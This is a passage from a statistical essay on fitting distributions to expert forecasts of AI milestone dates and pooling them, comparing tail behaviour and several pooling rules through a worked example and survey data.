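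Published alternatives exist for some formats. Perepolkin, Lindström and Sahlin (2025), in *Quantile-Parameterized Distributions for Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, review families of distributions whose parameters are the answers themselves. The Myerson and Johnson distributions take a median and two quantiles placed symmetrically around it, such as 10% and 90%. The metalog is a weighted sum of simple functions of the probability level, with weights found by solving linear equations. Among the reviewed families with an explicit quantile function, only the metalog accepts asymmetric sets of answers, such as probabilities of 10%, 30% and 50% for three fixed years.

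All three families can match the invented respondent's 10, 20 and 150 years exactly, but each needs some care:

- The Myerson distribution puts her 99% quantile at about 1,150 years. It also implies that the milestone cannot arrive within the first 9.2 years, which she never said.
- The Johnson distribution lets the analyst set the earliest possible date. With that date at zero, the 99% quantile is about 1,080 years.
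- The metalog fails when the analyst fits it to the years directly. It gives a 5% quantile of 16.7 years, later than the 10% quantile of 10 years, which is impossible. Perepolkin and colleagues warn that analysts must check for this. A metalog fitted to the logarithm of the years is valid, and gives a 99% quantile of about 1,850 years.

Matching the answers exactly is worth doing because it avoids overriding what the respondent said, but it doesn't determine the 99% quantile. Perepolkin and colleagues describe variants of the Myerson distribution that have heavier tails and still match the same three answers. With answers of 8, 20 and 50 years, the standard version is the lognormal from the first table, and one variant is the log-logistic. Another variant, based on the hyperbolic secant, has a 99.9% quantile of 496 years.

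### Why the pooled curve barely moves

Better fits hardly changed the survey's results, although Adamczewski had expected them to after finding so many poor ones. Replacing squared error with log loss left the pooled curve almost unchanged, as did replacing the gamma with the Weibull, the generalised gamma or his flexible distributions. He reports some bias in the gamma's errors and says he does not fully understand why this bias has so little effect.

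Averaging is probably part of the answer, because it limits the effect of poor fits. He judged more than 15% of the squared-error fits to be extremely poor. If 15% of the curves show 100% at a date where the respondents said 90%, the average at that date rises by only 1.5 percentage points. In practice, these errors fall at different dates for different respondents, and some of them cancel. So for a question such as "when does the pooled probability reach 50%?", the choice of distribution family matters little, and analysts should worry more about the wording of the question.

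This result does not carry over to the far tail. An error of 1.5 percentage points is small next to a probability of 50%, but it is half of a 3% tail probability. More fundamentally, Adamczewski could compare the fits only with the answers people gave, and those who gave years for fixed probabilities gave none beyond the 90% point. Distribution families that agree up to that point will produce similar pooled curves up to it, however much they differ beyond it.

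The forecaster with a median of 20 years and a 90% quantile of 50 makes this concrete. An analyst could keep the Weibull curve up to 50 years and attach a Pareto tail for the remaining 10%:

$$P(X > x) = 0.1\left(\frac{50}{x}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad x \ge 50.$$

This curve matches both answers for every positive $\alpha$. The plain Weibull has a 99% quantile of 85 years and a mean of 24.4 years. With $\alpha = 2$, the 99% quantile is 158 years. With $\alpha = 1$, it is 500 years and the mean is infinite. We cannot use the answers to choose between these curves, and asking more people the same questions would not help.

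For respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years, the unsupported part can start much earlier. Suppose one person gave the 2023 survey's median answers about all occupations: 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. Curves through the last two answers, all of which put the chance within 10 years below 1%, give these results:

| | Weibull | Log-logistic | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
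| Median (years) | 142 | 164 | 229 |
| 90% quantile (years) | 277 | 538 | 1,047 |

Here even the median is an extrapolation. So is the survey's 80% point for all occupations, 2843, which is 770 years after the last date in the fixed-years questions. The 2843 figure comes mostly from the fitted tails and should not count as a prediction by researchers.

### Checking a fit

The first check is to plot each curve against the answers it was fitted to. The error in Adamczewski's worst case would be hard to see on an ordinary CDF chart, because 90% and 99.98% are both near the top. It is easier to see on a chart of the probability that the milestone has *not* arrived, drawn on a logarithmic scale, where 10% and 0.02% are far apart. With a thousand respondents, no one will inspect every chart, but a program can list each person's largest error in odds and flag any above, say, a factor of two.

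The second check is to repeat the analysis with a lighter-tailed and a heavier-tailed family. Software that picks the family automatically does not replace this check. SHELF's *fitdist*, a widely used tool for turning expert judgements into distributions, reports the best-fitting family as the one with the smallest sum of squared errors in probability. According to its documentation, with three answers this is likely to be the skew-normal, because it has three parameters. The skew-normal also allows negative waiting times. If the analyst enters a lower limit, SHELF adds the gamma, lognormal and log-Student-*t* to the candidates.

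The log-Student-*t* needs particular caution. In an example in SHELF's guide, it fits one expert's answers best, although the guide says other families would probably also be adequate. The version in that example has three degrees of freedom and fits answers of 8, 20 and 50 years perfectly, as the lognormal does. But its 99% quantile is 254 years, its 99.9% quantile is about 6,070 years, and its mean is infinite. A negligible difference in squared error could therefore determine whether the ministry's expected bill is finite.

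If the light and heavy families lead to the same decision, the analyst can use either. If they don't, the analyst needs more information from the forecaster. Perepolkin and colleagues suggest asking for one more quantile beyond the original three, and moving to a heavier family if the answer is further out than the fitted curve implies. For the forecaster who answered 20 and 50 years, the chance of waiting more than 100 years is 0.3% under the Weibull, 1.2% under the lognormal and 2.1% under the log-logistic. Few people could choose reliably between those numbers, but an answer of 5% would show that all three tails are too light.

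The chart should mark where extrapolation begins, with a solid line between the lowest and highest answers and a dashed line outside them. If someone's highest answer was a 90% quantile of 50 years, the upper dashed part starts at 50 years and covers the remaining 10% of the probability. If their highest answer was instead a 10% chance within 50 years, the dashed part starts at the same point but covers 90%. For a pooled forecast, the analyst can report how much of the total weight belongs to people whose answers stop before any given date.

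Some methods also estimate the uncertainty of the fit. *Quantile Forecast Matching with a Bayesian Quantile Gaussian Process Model* (Wadsworth, 2025) presents one that treats the quantiles as uncertain and estimates a continuous distribution from them. The paper applies it to flu forecasts that the US Centers for Disease Control collected in 2023–24. With only three answers, though, any estimate of uncertainty beyond the last answer would depend mainly on the model's starting assumptions. Two dashed lines, one from a light-tailed family and one from a heavy-tailed family, make that dependence easier to see.

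## Choosing a rule for combining distributions

Once every source has a complete curve, the analyst has to choose a rule for combining them. Even with equal weights on the ministry's three sources, six common rules give medians ranging from 8 to 20 years. The probability they place beyond 100 years ranges from 0.14% to nearly 12%.

### Six rules, three sources

Let $F_i$ be the CDF of source $i$, $Q_i(p)$ its quantile at probability $p$, and $f_i$ its density. The weights $w_i$ add up to one, and each is a third here because choosing unequal weights is a separate problem.

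The linear pool averages the sources' probabilities at each date:

$$F(x) = \sum_i w_i F_i(x).$$

A, B and C give 88%, 34% and 18% for arrival within ten years, so the pool gives 47%. Drawing a date from this pool is like picking one source at random and then drawing a date from its forecast.

Quantile averaging fixes a probability and averages the dates that go with it:

$$Q(p) = \sum_i w_i Q_i(p).$$

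The three medians are 5, 15 and 40 years, so quantile averaging with equal weights gives a median of 20 years. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, call the linear pool vertical averaging and quantile averaging horizontal averaging, after the direction in which each method averages on a chart of CDFs. A geometric version, $Q(p) = \prod_i Q_i(p)^{w_i}$, averages the logarithms of the quantiles. With equal weights, its median is the cube root of 5 × 15 × 40, or 14.4 years.

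The median of the CDFs takes the middle probability at each date. From 2.1 years onwards, B's curve is in the middle, so this pool is nearly identical to B. Moving C's median from 40 years to 400 would hardly change the pool.

The logarithmic pool is a weighted geometric mean of the densities, with a constant $c$ that brings the total back to one:

$$f(x) = c \prod_i f_i(x)^{w_i}.$$

Pooling lognormals this way gives another lognormal, with

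$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \sum_i \frac{w_i}{\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \ln m = \sigma^2 \sum_i \frac{w_i \ln m_i}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

The log median is therefore an average in which more confident sources count for more. A has 66% of the influence and C has 11%, although the analyst weighted them equally.

The geometric mean of odds applies a similar idea to the probability of arrival by each date:

$$\frac{F(x)}{1-F(x)} = \prod_i \left(\frac{F_i(x)}{1-F_i(x)}\right)^{w_i}.$$

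The chance of a wait longer than 100 years is 27% under C, 2.9% under B and about 3 in 10 million under A. The linear pool averages these to 10%. The geometric mean of odds gives 0.15%, because it multiplies the odds together and A's odds are tiny.

| Rule | Median (years) | 90% quantile | 99% quantile | Mean | Within 10 years | Beyond 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 11.3 | 100 | 673 | 51.3 | 47% | 10.0% |
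| Quantile averaging | 20 | 113 | 495 | 51.3 | 29% | 11.6% |
| Geometric quantile averaging | 14.4 | 54 | 160 | 24.6 | 36% | 3.0% |
| Median of the CDFs | 15 | 54 | 154 | 24.7 | 34% | 2.9% |
| Logarithmic pool | 8.1 | 24 | 57 | 11.5 | 60% | 0.14% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 10.4 | 27 | 60 | 13.7 | 48% | 0.15% |

The ministry would probably take the ten-year lease if it used the logarithmic pool, which gives 60%, and might well buy if it used quantile averaging, which gives 29%. Its expected bill ranges from 11.5 million to 51.3 million.

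### What the rules do to a heavy tail

The rules differ more clearly for power laws than for lognormals, and in one case the difference is reversed. Suppose three sources have Pareto tails, $P(X > x) = (\theta_i/x)^{\alpha_i}$, with tail exponents of 0.5, 2 and 4. For large enough $x$, only the source with exponent 0.5 still gives $X > x$ a noticeable probability. This source has weight $w$, exponent $\alpha = 0.5$ and smallest value $\theta$.

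The linear pool multiplies that source's probability by its weight:

$$P_{\text{lin}}(X > x) \approx w\left(\frac{\theta}{x}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Quantile averaging multiplies its dates instead. The source's date with probability $q$ beyond it is $\theta q^{-1/\alpha}$, and for small $q$ the other sources' dates are negligible beside it. The pooled date is therefore about $x = w\theta q^{-1/\alpha}$. Solving for $q$ gives

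$$P_{\text{quant}}(X > x) \approx \left(\frac{w\theta}{x}\right)^{\alpha} = w^{\alpha-1} \cdot P_{\text{lin}}(X > x).$$

Since $w$ is less than one, the factor $w^{\alpha-1}$ is greater than one when $\alpha$ is below 1, so quantile averaging then has the heavier tail. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and a weight of a third, it leaves 1.7 times as much probability in the far tail as the linear pool. This is because the probability in such a heavy tail falls so slowly with the date that cutting every date to a third removes less of it than cutting the probability itself to a third. The two methods tie at $\alpha = 1$, the largest value for which the mean is infinite. Above that, quantile averaging has the lighter tail, and with $\alpha = 2$ and the same weight it leaves a third as much probability in the far tail as the linear pool.

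The same kind of calculation gives the tail exponent for the other rules.

| Rule | Tail exponent of the pool | For exponents 0.5, 2 and 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | smallest | 0.5 | infinite |
| Quantile averaging | smallest | 0.5 | infinite |
| Geometric quantile averaging | harmonic mean | 1.09 | finite |
| Median of the CDFs | middle one | 2 | finite |
| Logarithmic pool | arithmetic mean | 2.17 | finite |
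| Geometric mean of odds | arithmetic mean | 2.17 | finite |

If one source's tail falls exponentially, the logarithmic pool's tail does too, regardless of the other sources. The pool also assigns zero probability to dates beyond any source's maximum date.

Probability on "never" is the extreme case. Suppose C puts 20% on "never" while A and B put nothing there. The linear pool gives "never" 6.7%. Quantile averaging gives it the full 20%, because C's quantiles above 80% are infinite, and averaging an infinite wait with two finite ones gives an infinite wait. Under this rule, the pooled probability of "never" always equals the highest that any source gives, however small that source's weight. The median of the CDFs, the logarithmic pool and the geometric mean of odds all give zero. Taylor and Meng restrict quantile averaging to CDFs that rise all the way to 1, which rules this case out.

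A related mistake is to pool a parameter instead of the distributions. Suppose one source gives a milestone a 20% chance every year and another gives it 1%, so their mean waits are 5 and 100 years. Averaging the yearly chances gives 10.5%, which implies a mean wait of 9.5 years. The linear pool of the two distributions has a mean of 52.5 years. The sceptical source contributes 50 of those years, but its long tail almost disappears when the yearly chances are averaged.

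### Is quantile averaging too narrow?

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) proved in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* that averaging quantiles gives a distribution with the same mean as averaging probabilities (the linear pool), but a lower variance. A draw from the quantile average is the mean of all the sources' dates at a randomly chosen probability level. A draw from the linear pool is the date of one randomly chosen source at a level chosen the same way. Using one source's date instead of the average leaves the mean unchanged but adds spread.

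The argument holds only if both pools use the same weights. The claim about means also requires finite means, and the claim about variance requires finite variances. A, B and C meet these conditions, and the standard deviation is 214 years for the linear pool and 131 for quantile averaging. The power law with exponent 0.5 has neither a finite mean nor a finite variance, so the reversal in its tail doesn't contradict the theorem. Even where the theorem holds, lower variance doesn't mean less probability beyond every date. Quantile averaging leaves more probability than the linear pool beyond 100 years, and less only further out, from roughly the 94% quantile.

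Whether lower variance is an improvement depends on why the sources disagree. Taylor and Meng illustrate the two rules with two bell curves centred at −0.15 and 0.15, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Quantile averaging gives a bell curve centred at zero with the same standard deviation, so the combined forecast no longer reflects the disagreement. The linear pool has two peaks and a standard deviation of 0.18. Its variance is the average variance of the sources plus the average squared distance of their means from the pooled mean. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2025) extends this decomposition to other measures of uncertainty.

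Quantile averaging's narrow curve would be right if the two forecasters had the same information and only read the scale differently, because their errors would partly cancel. If they disagreed about how the world works, the truth would probably be near one of the two humps, and quantile averaging would put most of its probability where neither forecaster expects the answer.

The linear pool also has a fault. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) shows that pooling tends to increase spread, and that a linear pool of calibrated forecasts is not calibrated. (A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.) For example, suppose the outcome is the sum of two independent unknowns, each with mean zero and variance 1, and each source knows a different one. Each source's forecast is calibrated and has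 variance 1. The error of the midpoint between the forecasts' means has a variance of 0.5, but the linear pool has an average variance of 1.5. Quantile averaging gives a variance of 1, which is better but still too wide.

The linear pool's extra width is a useful correction when the sources are overconfident, but a fault when they are calibrated. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, thinks that expert judgements are usually overconfident. He points out that quantile averaging is equivalent to taking the harmonic mean of the densities at matching quantiles, and he compared it with other rules on data from 49 expert-judgement studies. A statistical test rejected the accuracy of the quantile averages at the 5% level in 28 studies, and at the 0.1% level in 15. It rejected the equally weighted linear pool in 2 studies at the 5% level and 1 at the 0.1%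 level. An accurate method would fail at the 5% level in two or three of the 49 studies by chance, so the linear pool did about as well as it could on this test.

Lichtendahl and colleagues found the opposite with forecasts of growth and inflation from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. Quantile averaging did better than the linear pool, both when the pool was overconfident and when it was underconfident. Results elsewhere are mixed. Taylor and Meng list two studies of electricity prices that favour the linear pool and one that favours quantile averaging, while a study of wave heights found little difference.

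None of these forecasts concerned an event that may be decades away and may never happen. The experts in Cooke's studies seem more like AI forecasters than electricity models do, because they also made judgements with little data. This resemblance favours the linear pool, but only by analogy.

### Averaging at an angle

Taylor and Meng propose a compromise between quantile averaging and the linear pool. They draw parallel lines at a chosen angle across the chart of CDFs, find where each line crosses every source's curve, and average the crossing points. An angle of 0° gives quantile averaging and 90° gives the linear pool. The combined distribution has the same mean at every angle. At angles in between, its variance is always below the linear pool's and, under further assumptions, above the quantile average's. The analyst picks the angle that would have scored best on past forecasts. In the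 example with two bell curves, the two humps appear only above about 85°, so Taylor and Meng advise trying the whole range of angles.

In *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, Yu, Taylor and Meng let the angle change along the curve because they found, in forecasts of Covid deaths, that one rule could be better in the tails and the other in the middle. Their radial averaging can produce a narrower distribution than quantile averaging does, or a wider one than the linear pool does.

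For AI timelines, neither method has what it most needs, a record of similar forecasts with known outcomes. The angle also depends on the units, since 45° on a chart in years is a different rule from 45° on a chart in months. At any fixed angle above zero, the compromise disappears in the far tail, where the result is almost the same as the linear pool's. All the CDFs are close to 1 there, so a sloping line crosses them at almost the same date, and averaging along it is almost the same as averaging vertically.

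### The case for geometric pooling

People who prefer geometric rules usually start with cases involving small probabilities. In Adamczewski's example, one forecaster says 10% and another says 1%, so the average is 5.5%. If the second forecaster had said 0.1% instead, the average would barely change, to 5.05%, even though that forecast is ten times smaller. The geometric mean of odds would fall from 3.2% to 1.0%.

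The logarithmic pool also handles new evidence consistently. Suppose five years pass without the milestone. The ministry can rule out those years in each source's forecast and then pool, or pool first and then rule them out. The logarithmic pool gives a 44% chance of arrival in the next five years either way. The linear pool gives 36% if the ministry updates first and 30% if it pools first. Statisticians call getting the same result in either order external Bayesianity. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, list it among the standard axioms for pooling. The linear pool lacks this property, but for more than two outcomes, it is the only rule that respects unanimity and makes the pooled probability of an event depend only on the sources' probabilities of that event.

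The linear pool's inconsistency can also be defended. If one of the three sources is right and nobody knows which, five years without the milestone is evidence against A, which gave a 50% chance of reaching it in that time. Pooling first and then updating correctly lowers A's weight from 33% to 22%. Updating first and then pooling with equal weights discards this evidence against A. An analyst who uses the linear pool should therefore keep the updated weights.

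Neyman and Roughgarden connect each pool to a way of scoring forecasts. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so a forecaster who gave it 0.1% scores much worse than one who gave it 1%. The quadratic score is based on squared errors and differs little between the two. Neyman and Roughgarden compare the combined forecast's score with the weighted average of the individual experts' scores. The logarithmic pool guarantees the best worst-case margin over that average under the logarithmic score, and the linear pool does so under the quadratic score. Part of the disagreement about pooling is therefore about how heavily to penalize giving a very low probability to something that happens.

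Krüger makes a similar case for the linear pool under the continuous ranked probability score. This score adds up the squared gaps between a forecast's CDF and a step from 0 to 1 at the actual date. Whatever that date is, the pool beats the sources' average score by exactly their disagreement, measured by the squared gaps between their CDFs and the pool's. The argument does not cover the logarithmic score. It also requires the average distance between two random draws to be finite, which fails if the mean is infinite.

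### The case for averaging probabilities

The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* objects that the geometric mean of odds can give probabilities that don't add up to one. Suppose three experts consider three events, exactly one of which will happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean of odds gives every event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. A commenter replied that one can rescale the results to total 100%. The author answered that the first event's probability would then rise merely because someone had also asked about the other two.

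The ministry's forecasts have the same problem, but worse. If the only question is whether the milestone arrives within ten years, the geometric mean of odds gives 48%. Dividing time into ever finer intervals, taking the geometric mean of the probabilities in each and rescaling approaches the logarithmic pool, which gives 60%. The forecasts are the same, so the 12-point difference comes entirely from how the analyst divided the question.

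The essay also argues that averaging probabilities is exactly right when one model or expert is roughly correct, the others add nothing, and nobody can tell which one it is. Averaging probabilities also limits the damage from a bad source. With ten equally weighted sources, one bad source can move an average probability by at most 10 percentage points, but it can move an average of log odds without limit. A commenter objected with the example of a lottery in which nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and one puts it at 1 in 10. Averaging these probabilities gives about 1 in 100, which makes the ticket look like a bargain. The author conceded that averaging is wrong when we know that the true chance is well established and a few people are confused.

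Another commenter built a simulation that favours averaging log odds. All the experts watch the same evidence accumulate, but each stops at a random time. Those who stop later tend to have more extreme probabilities and better information, so a rule that gives extreme views more influence does better. The advantage grows as the evidence becomes more volatile. The commenter also said that on single yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, medians and averages of log odds consistently beat averages of probabilities. The gap was modest on 847 resolved questions with all forecasters weighted equally: the mean squared error was 0.130 for the average of log odds, 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the average probability.

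This is evidence for geometric pooling of single probabilities, but it applies poorly to the tail of a date forecast. Geometric pooling gives extreme probabilities a lot of influence, which makes sense only if they reflect what the forecaster believes. A's "3 in 10 million" comes from a fitted lognormal, not from anything A's author knows about the next century.

### How the forecasts arose

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, argue that the correct rule depends on how the reports came about. They worked out the conditions under which each rule gives the correct probability, then simulated those conditions and measured how much worse the results were with the wrong rule. Their experiments cover two sources and a single yes-or-no question.

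If the sources describe alternative cases, only one of which applies, the linear pool is correct. If both sources started from the same probability and each has independent evidence, the analyst should multiply their odds and divide by the starting odds. Geometric pooling is correct in narrower cases, such as when both sources repeat the same evidence. (If they report that evidence without distortion, they will agree, and the linear pool will give the same answer.) It is also correct when each source has independent evidence but doubles the log odds. For reports of 30% and 80% and a starting probability of 50%, the linear pool gives 55%, geometric pooling 57% and multiplying the odds 63%. Because all three are above 50%, a test that checks only yes-or-no answers could not distinguish between them.

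Multiplying odds, unlike averaging, can give a result outside the range of the experts' forecasts. In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, two experts begin at 50%, find independent evidence and both move to 25%. The correct combined probability is 10%. If they had begun at 10% and both moved up to 25%, it would be 50%.

The starting probability matters just as much for the ministry. If A, B and C had independent evidence about arrival within ten years, their forecasts of 88%, 34% and 18% would combine to 44% if they had all started from 50%, and to 81% if they had all started from 30%. AI forecasters rarely publish a starting probability, and their evidence is far from independent, since they read the same papers and watch the same benchmarks.

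Forecasts of AI capabilities often rest on different assumptions. For example, a model might extrapolate computing power while a survey respondent expects decades of obstacles. At most one of these forecasts is close to the truth, so the linear pool suits them better than any rule that assumes independent evidence. Averaging quantiles is reasonable, however, for two versions of the same model that use slightly different data.

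### The rules on AI Impacts' data

Averaging the raw dates fails on the answers to the 2023 AI Impacts survey, as these figures from Adamczewski show for respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities.

| Years until a chance of | All tasks, mean | All tasks, median | All occupations, mean | All occupations, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41 | 5 | 508,000 | 40 |
| 50% | 1,310 | 20 | 784,000 | 70 |
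| 90% | 457,000 | 50 | 1,010,000 | 100 |

In a group of 500, a single answer of 392 million years would be enough to produce a mean of 784,000 years. Quantile averaging behaves this way when a tail is extremely heavy, because nothing limits how far one late answer can move the result. Adamczewski considered the geometric mean of the years but ran into numerical and conceptual problems with that too. The median was the only method he could apply to combine dates.

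The geometric mean of odds fails for a different reason: a single 0% makes the pooled probability zero, a single 100% makes it one, and if both occur it is undefined. Many respondents answered 0% or 100%, and at nearly every date many of the fitted curves were indistinguishable from one or the other. The median answer for all occupations within ten years was 0%, so at least half of the respondents who got that question gave an answer that could override all the others. Software adds a bias because computers can store a probability of $10^{-18}$ but round $1 - 10^{-18}$ to exactly 1, so extreme confidence in arrival is rounded to certainty sooner than extreme doubt is.

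One remedy is to limit extreme probabilities, or winsorise them, before taking odds. A limit of 1% would raise every probability below 1% to 1% and lower every probability above 99% to 99%. Adamczewski tried several limits on this survey and found that with a limit of 10%, the geometric mean of odds roughly matched the plain average of probabilities. He considers that limit too severe because the survey asked for answers at 10% and 90%. He rejects the method for headline results because they change so much with the choice of limit.

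The ministry's chance of a wait beyond 100 years shows how much:

| Limit on each source's probability | Geometric mean of odds, beyond 100 years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15% |
| 0.1% | 2.2% |
| 1% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 14% |

The limit affects the result more than the forecasts do. It also creates a tail that none of the original forecasts has. With a limit of 1%, every source's forecast and the pool have at least a 1% chance of a longer wait, however distant the date. That amounts to putting 1% on "never", which makes the mean infinite.

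That leaves the average of the probabilities, which AI Impacts uses, and the median. Adamczewski found that the median curve starts below the average and later crosses above it, so the median gives lower chances of both early and very late arrival. He found this for all-tasks automation, all-occupations automation and the four individual jobs he plotted. The median and average of A, B and C follow the same pattern, crossing at 24 years, where both give 68%.

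The median starts below the mean and ends above it because the distribution of answers changes with the forecast date. For all occupations by 2040 or 2060, most respondents give very low probabilities, and a minority with high ones raises the mean. For 2080 and 2100, answers cluster near zero and near one. For 2200, the median is above the mean, and for 2500, most respondents are nearly certain of arrival while a sceptical minority lowers the mean.

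The median is fragile when forecasts fall into two clusters. Suppose 51 of 100 respondents are certain that a milestone will come within 50 years and 49 are certain that it never will. The median probability that it comes by year 50 is 100%, and the mean is 51%. If two of the 51 switched to "never", the median would fall to zero and the mean to 49%. The median curve is steep here because a narrow majority happened to fall on one side, so its steepness is weak evidence of how confident anyone is.

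Adamczewski nevertheless chose the median for his own summary, mainly because it gives the same curve whether one takes it across probabilities or across dates. He suspected that this was a theorem and asked readers for a proof. Taylor and Meng credit a proof to Hora and colleagues (2013). With an even number of sources, however, the analyst has to average the two middle values, and the two curves can then differ. Adamczewski rated the choice's effect on the results as high and his confidence that it was an improvement as very low.

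Adamczewski's summary merges the questions about tasks and occupations and gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, a span of 55 years. In AI Impacts' average of probabilities, the span is 79 years for tasks and 792 for occupations. Merging two questions that differ so much should widen the span, so the narrowing must come mostly from using the median, which removes the very late dates that a large minority of researchers take seriously. Adamczewski partly makes up for this by also showing the middle half of the answers, which runs from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103.

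### Matching the rule to the sources

For AI milestones, the linear pool is the best default if the upper tail matters to the decision. It handles answers of 0%, 100% and "never", and it limits the effect of any one absurd answer. It also lets anyone who doubts the tail trace it to individual forecasts. Of the ministry's 10% beyond 100 years, for example, nine percentage points come from C and one from B. The pool may be too wide if the sources are well calibrated, so the median is a useful check. If the median and the linear pool lead to different decisions, a minority of the sources accounts for the difference, and the analyst should look at their reasons before choosing.

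| What the analyst knows about the sources | Rule | Effect on the upper tail |
|---|---|---|
| They rest on rival assumptions, and nobody knows which is right | Linear pool | Keeps each source's tail, and any "never", in proportion to its weight |
| They are respondents to a large survey, and some answers are careless or joking | Linear pool of probabilities, with the median and the middle half of answers beside it | The median drops a sceptical minority; the linear pool keeps it |
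| They saw much the same evidence, and each meant its extreme probabilities | Logarithmic pool for dates, geometric mean of odds for one yes-or-no question | The most confident source thins the tail for everyone |
| They have independent evidence and a known common starting probability | Multiplied odds, with the extra copies of the starting odds removed | Depends heavily on the starting probability |
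| They agree on the shape but misjudge the centre in different directions, and all have finite variance | Quantile averaging, or angular averaging if past outcomes can set the angle | Quantile averaging thins the far tail; angular averaging keeps the linear pool's |
| They differ by a factor, for example in the assumed speed of progress | Geometric quantile averaging | Shortens the latest dates, but any source's "never" carries over in full |

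## Combining forecasts that stop at an upper limit

Suppose the forecasts from the ministry's three sources all stop at 50 years. The cutoff removes 0.006% of A's probability, 11% of B's and 44% of C's. How the analyst handles this missing probability can matter as much as the choice of pooling rule.

### Four procedures

Let $L$ be the upper limit, so that $F_i(L)$ is the probability source $i$ gives to the capability arriving by $L$. This section uses a linear pool unless stated otherwise.

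One option is to renormalise each source, so that it totals 100% within the limit, and then pool the results:

$$F_{\text{each}}(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{F_i(x)}{F_i(L)}, \qquad x \le L.$$

Another is to pool the incomplete forecasts and renormalise once at the end:

$$F_{\text{once}}(x) = \frac{\sum_i w_i F_i(x)}{\sum_i w_i F_i(L)}, \qquad x \le L.$$

The analyst can also leave the pool alone up to the limit and report the missing probability as a single lump above it:

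$$F(x) = \sum_i w_i F_i(x) \quad (x \le L), \qquad M = 1 - \sum_i w_i F_i(L).$$

Finally, the analyst can rebuild the tail by spreading the lump $M$ over later dates. This takes two assumptions: the share $\nu$ of the lump that belongs to "never", and a curve $S(x)$ that falls from 1 at the limit towards zero and describes how the rest thins out:

$$P(X > x) = M\,\bigl[\nu + (1-\nu)\,S(x)\bigr], \qquad x \ge L.$$

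Combining the ministry's sources with equal weights and a 50-year limit gives these results. The last row uses two tails described later in this section.

| | Median (years) | 90% quantile (years) | Mean (years) | Within 10 years | Beyond 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete forecasts | 11.3 | 100 | 51.3 | 47% | 18.5% |
| Renormalise each source, then pool | 9.3 | 33.5 | 13.9 | 53% | 0% |
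| Pool, then renormalise | 8.3 | 31 | 12.8 | 57% | 0% |
| Keep the lump | 11.3 | more than 50 | at least 19.7 | 47% | 18.5%, dates unknown |
| Rebuild the tail | 11.3 | 87 to 106 | 31 to infinite | 47% | 18.5% |

Compared with combining the complete forecasts, renormalising in either order raises the probability of arrival within ten years above 50% and lowers the 90% quantile by about two thirds. Most of the shift comes from C, whose own median drops from 40 years to 16.7.

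The sources rarely all stop at the same date. More likely, one of them was truncated and renormalised before the analyst received it, and the analyst doesn't notice. If this happened only to C, the pool's median is 9.6 years and its probability beyond 50 years is 3.8%, all of it from B. Truncating C has removed four fifths of the pool's probability beyond 50 years, but the combined curve looks normal.

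### Why the order matters

The formula for renormalising after pooling can be rewritten as an average of the renormalised sources with new weights:

$$F_{\text{once}}(x) = \sum_i w_i'\,\frac{F_i(x)}{F_i(L)}, \qquad w_i' = \frac{w_i F_i(L)}{\sum_j w_j F_j(L)}.$$

A source that puts more probability beyond the limit gets a smaller new weight. A's weight rises from 33% to 41% and B's to 36%, while C's falls to 23%. C loses its late dates and also has less influence on the early ones, so the median falls to 8.3 years rather than 9.3.

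*Combining Evidence* (2022) shows that when new information rules out some outcomes, a linear pool remains a linear combination of the updated sources, but the weights change unless one source already had all the weight. Cutting forecasts at an upper limit before pooling also gives the same result as cutting afterwards if every source puts the same probability within the limit.

The order of cutting and pooling makes no difference to the logarithmic pool because, as *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) points out, removing some outcomes leaves the ratios between the probabilities of the others unchanged. For A, B and C, the logarithmic pool cut at 50 years has a median of 7.9 years either way. This is a weak reason to use it here, though, because pooling alone removes most of C's tail, leaving only 1.5% of the probability beyond 50 years.

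It can be reasonable to give a forecast less weight after it proves wrong, as with A when five years passed without the milestone. Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, adds that a decision maker who sees only the experts' updated forecasts can't tell which experts had given the event a low probability.

By the same reasoning, the ministry should trust C less if it learned that the milestone would arrive within 50 years. The form's upper limit is not evidence that the milestone will arrive by then, yet C loses nearly a third of its weight for answering honestly.

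### When the question is conditional

Renormalising is right when the question is conditional. For example, an insurer that agrees to refund the ministry's costs if the milestone arrives within 50 years may want to know when it would have to pay, assuming it pays at all. Dates more than 50 years away are then irrelevant.

The order still matters. The insurer should pool first and renormalise afterwards if A, B and C are rival accounts and one of them is correct. Tammet and colleagues find that averaging probabilities is exact in this situation. C makes a payout much less likely than A does, so a payout would be evidence against C, and the median of 8.3 years reflects this. Renormalising each source first assumes that a payout would not be evidence for or against any of them. However, an analyst may have no alternative if the sources published only their conditional forecasts, because these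 no longer contain the $F_i(L)$ needed to calculate the new weights.

Some questions make sense only if a particular event happens. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Tom Davidson of the funder Open Philanthropy asks how long it will take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Conditional on AGI by 2100, he gives about a 25% chance that this takes less than a year, 50% less than three years, and 80% less than ten. A future without AGI has no such interval, so excluding it loses no information.

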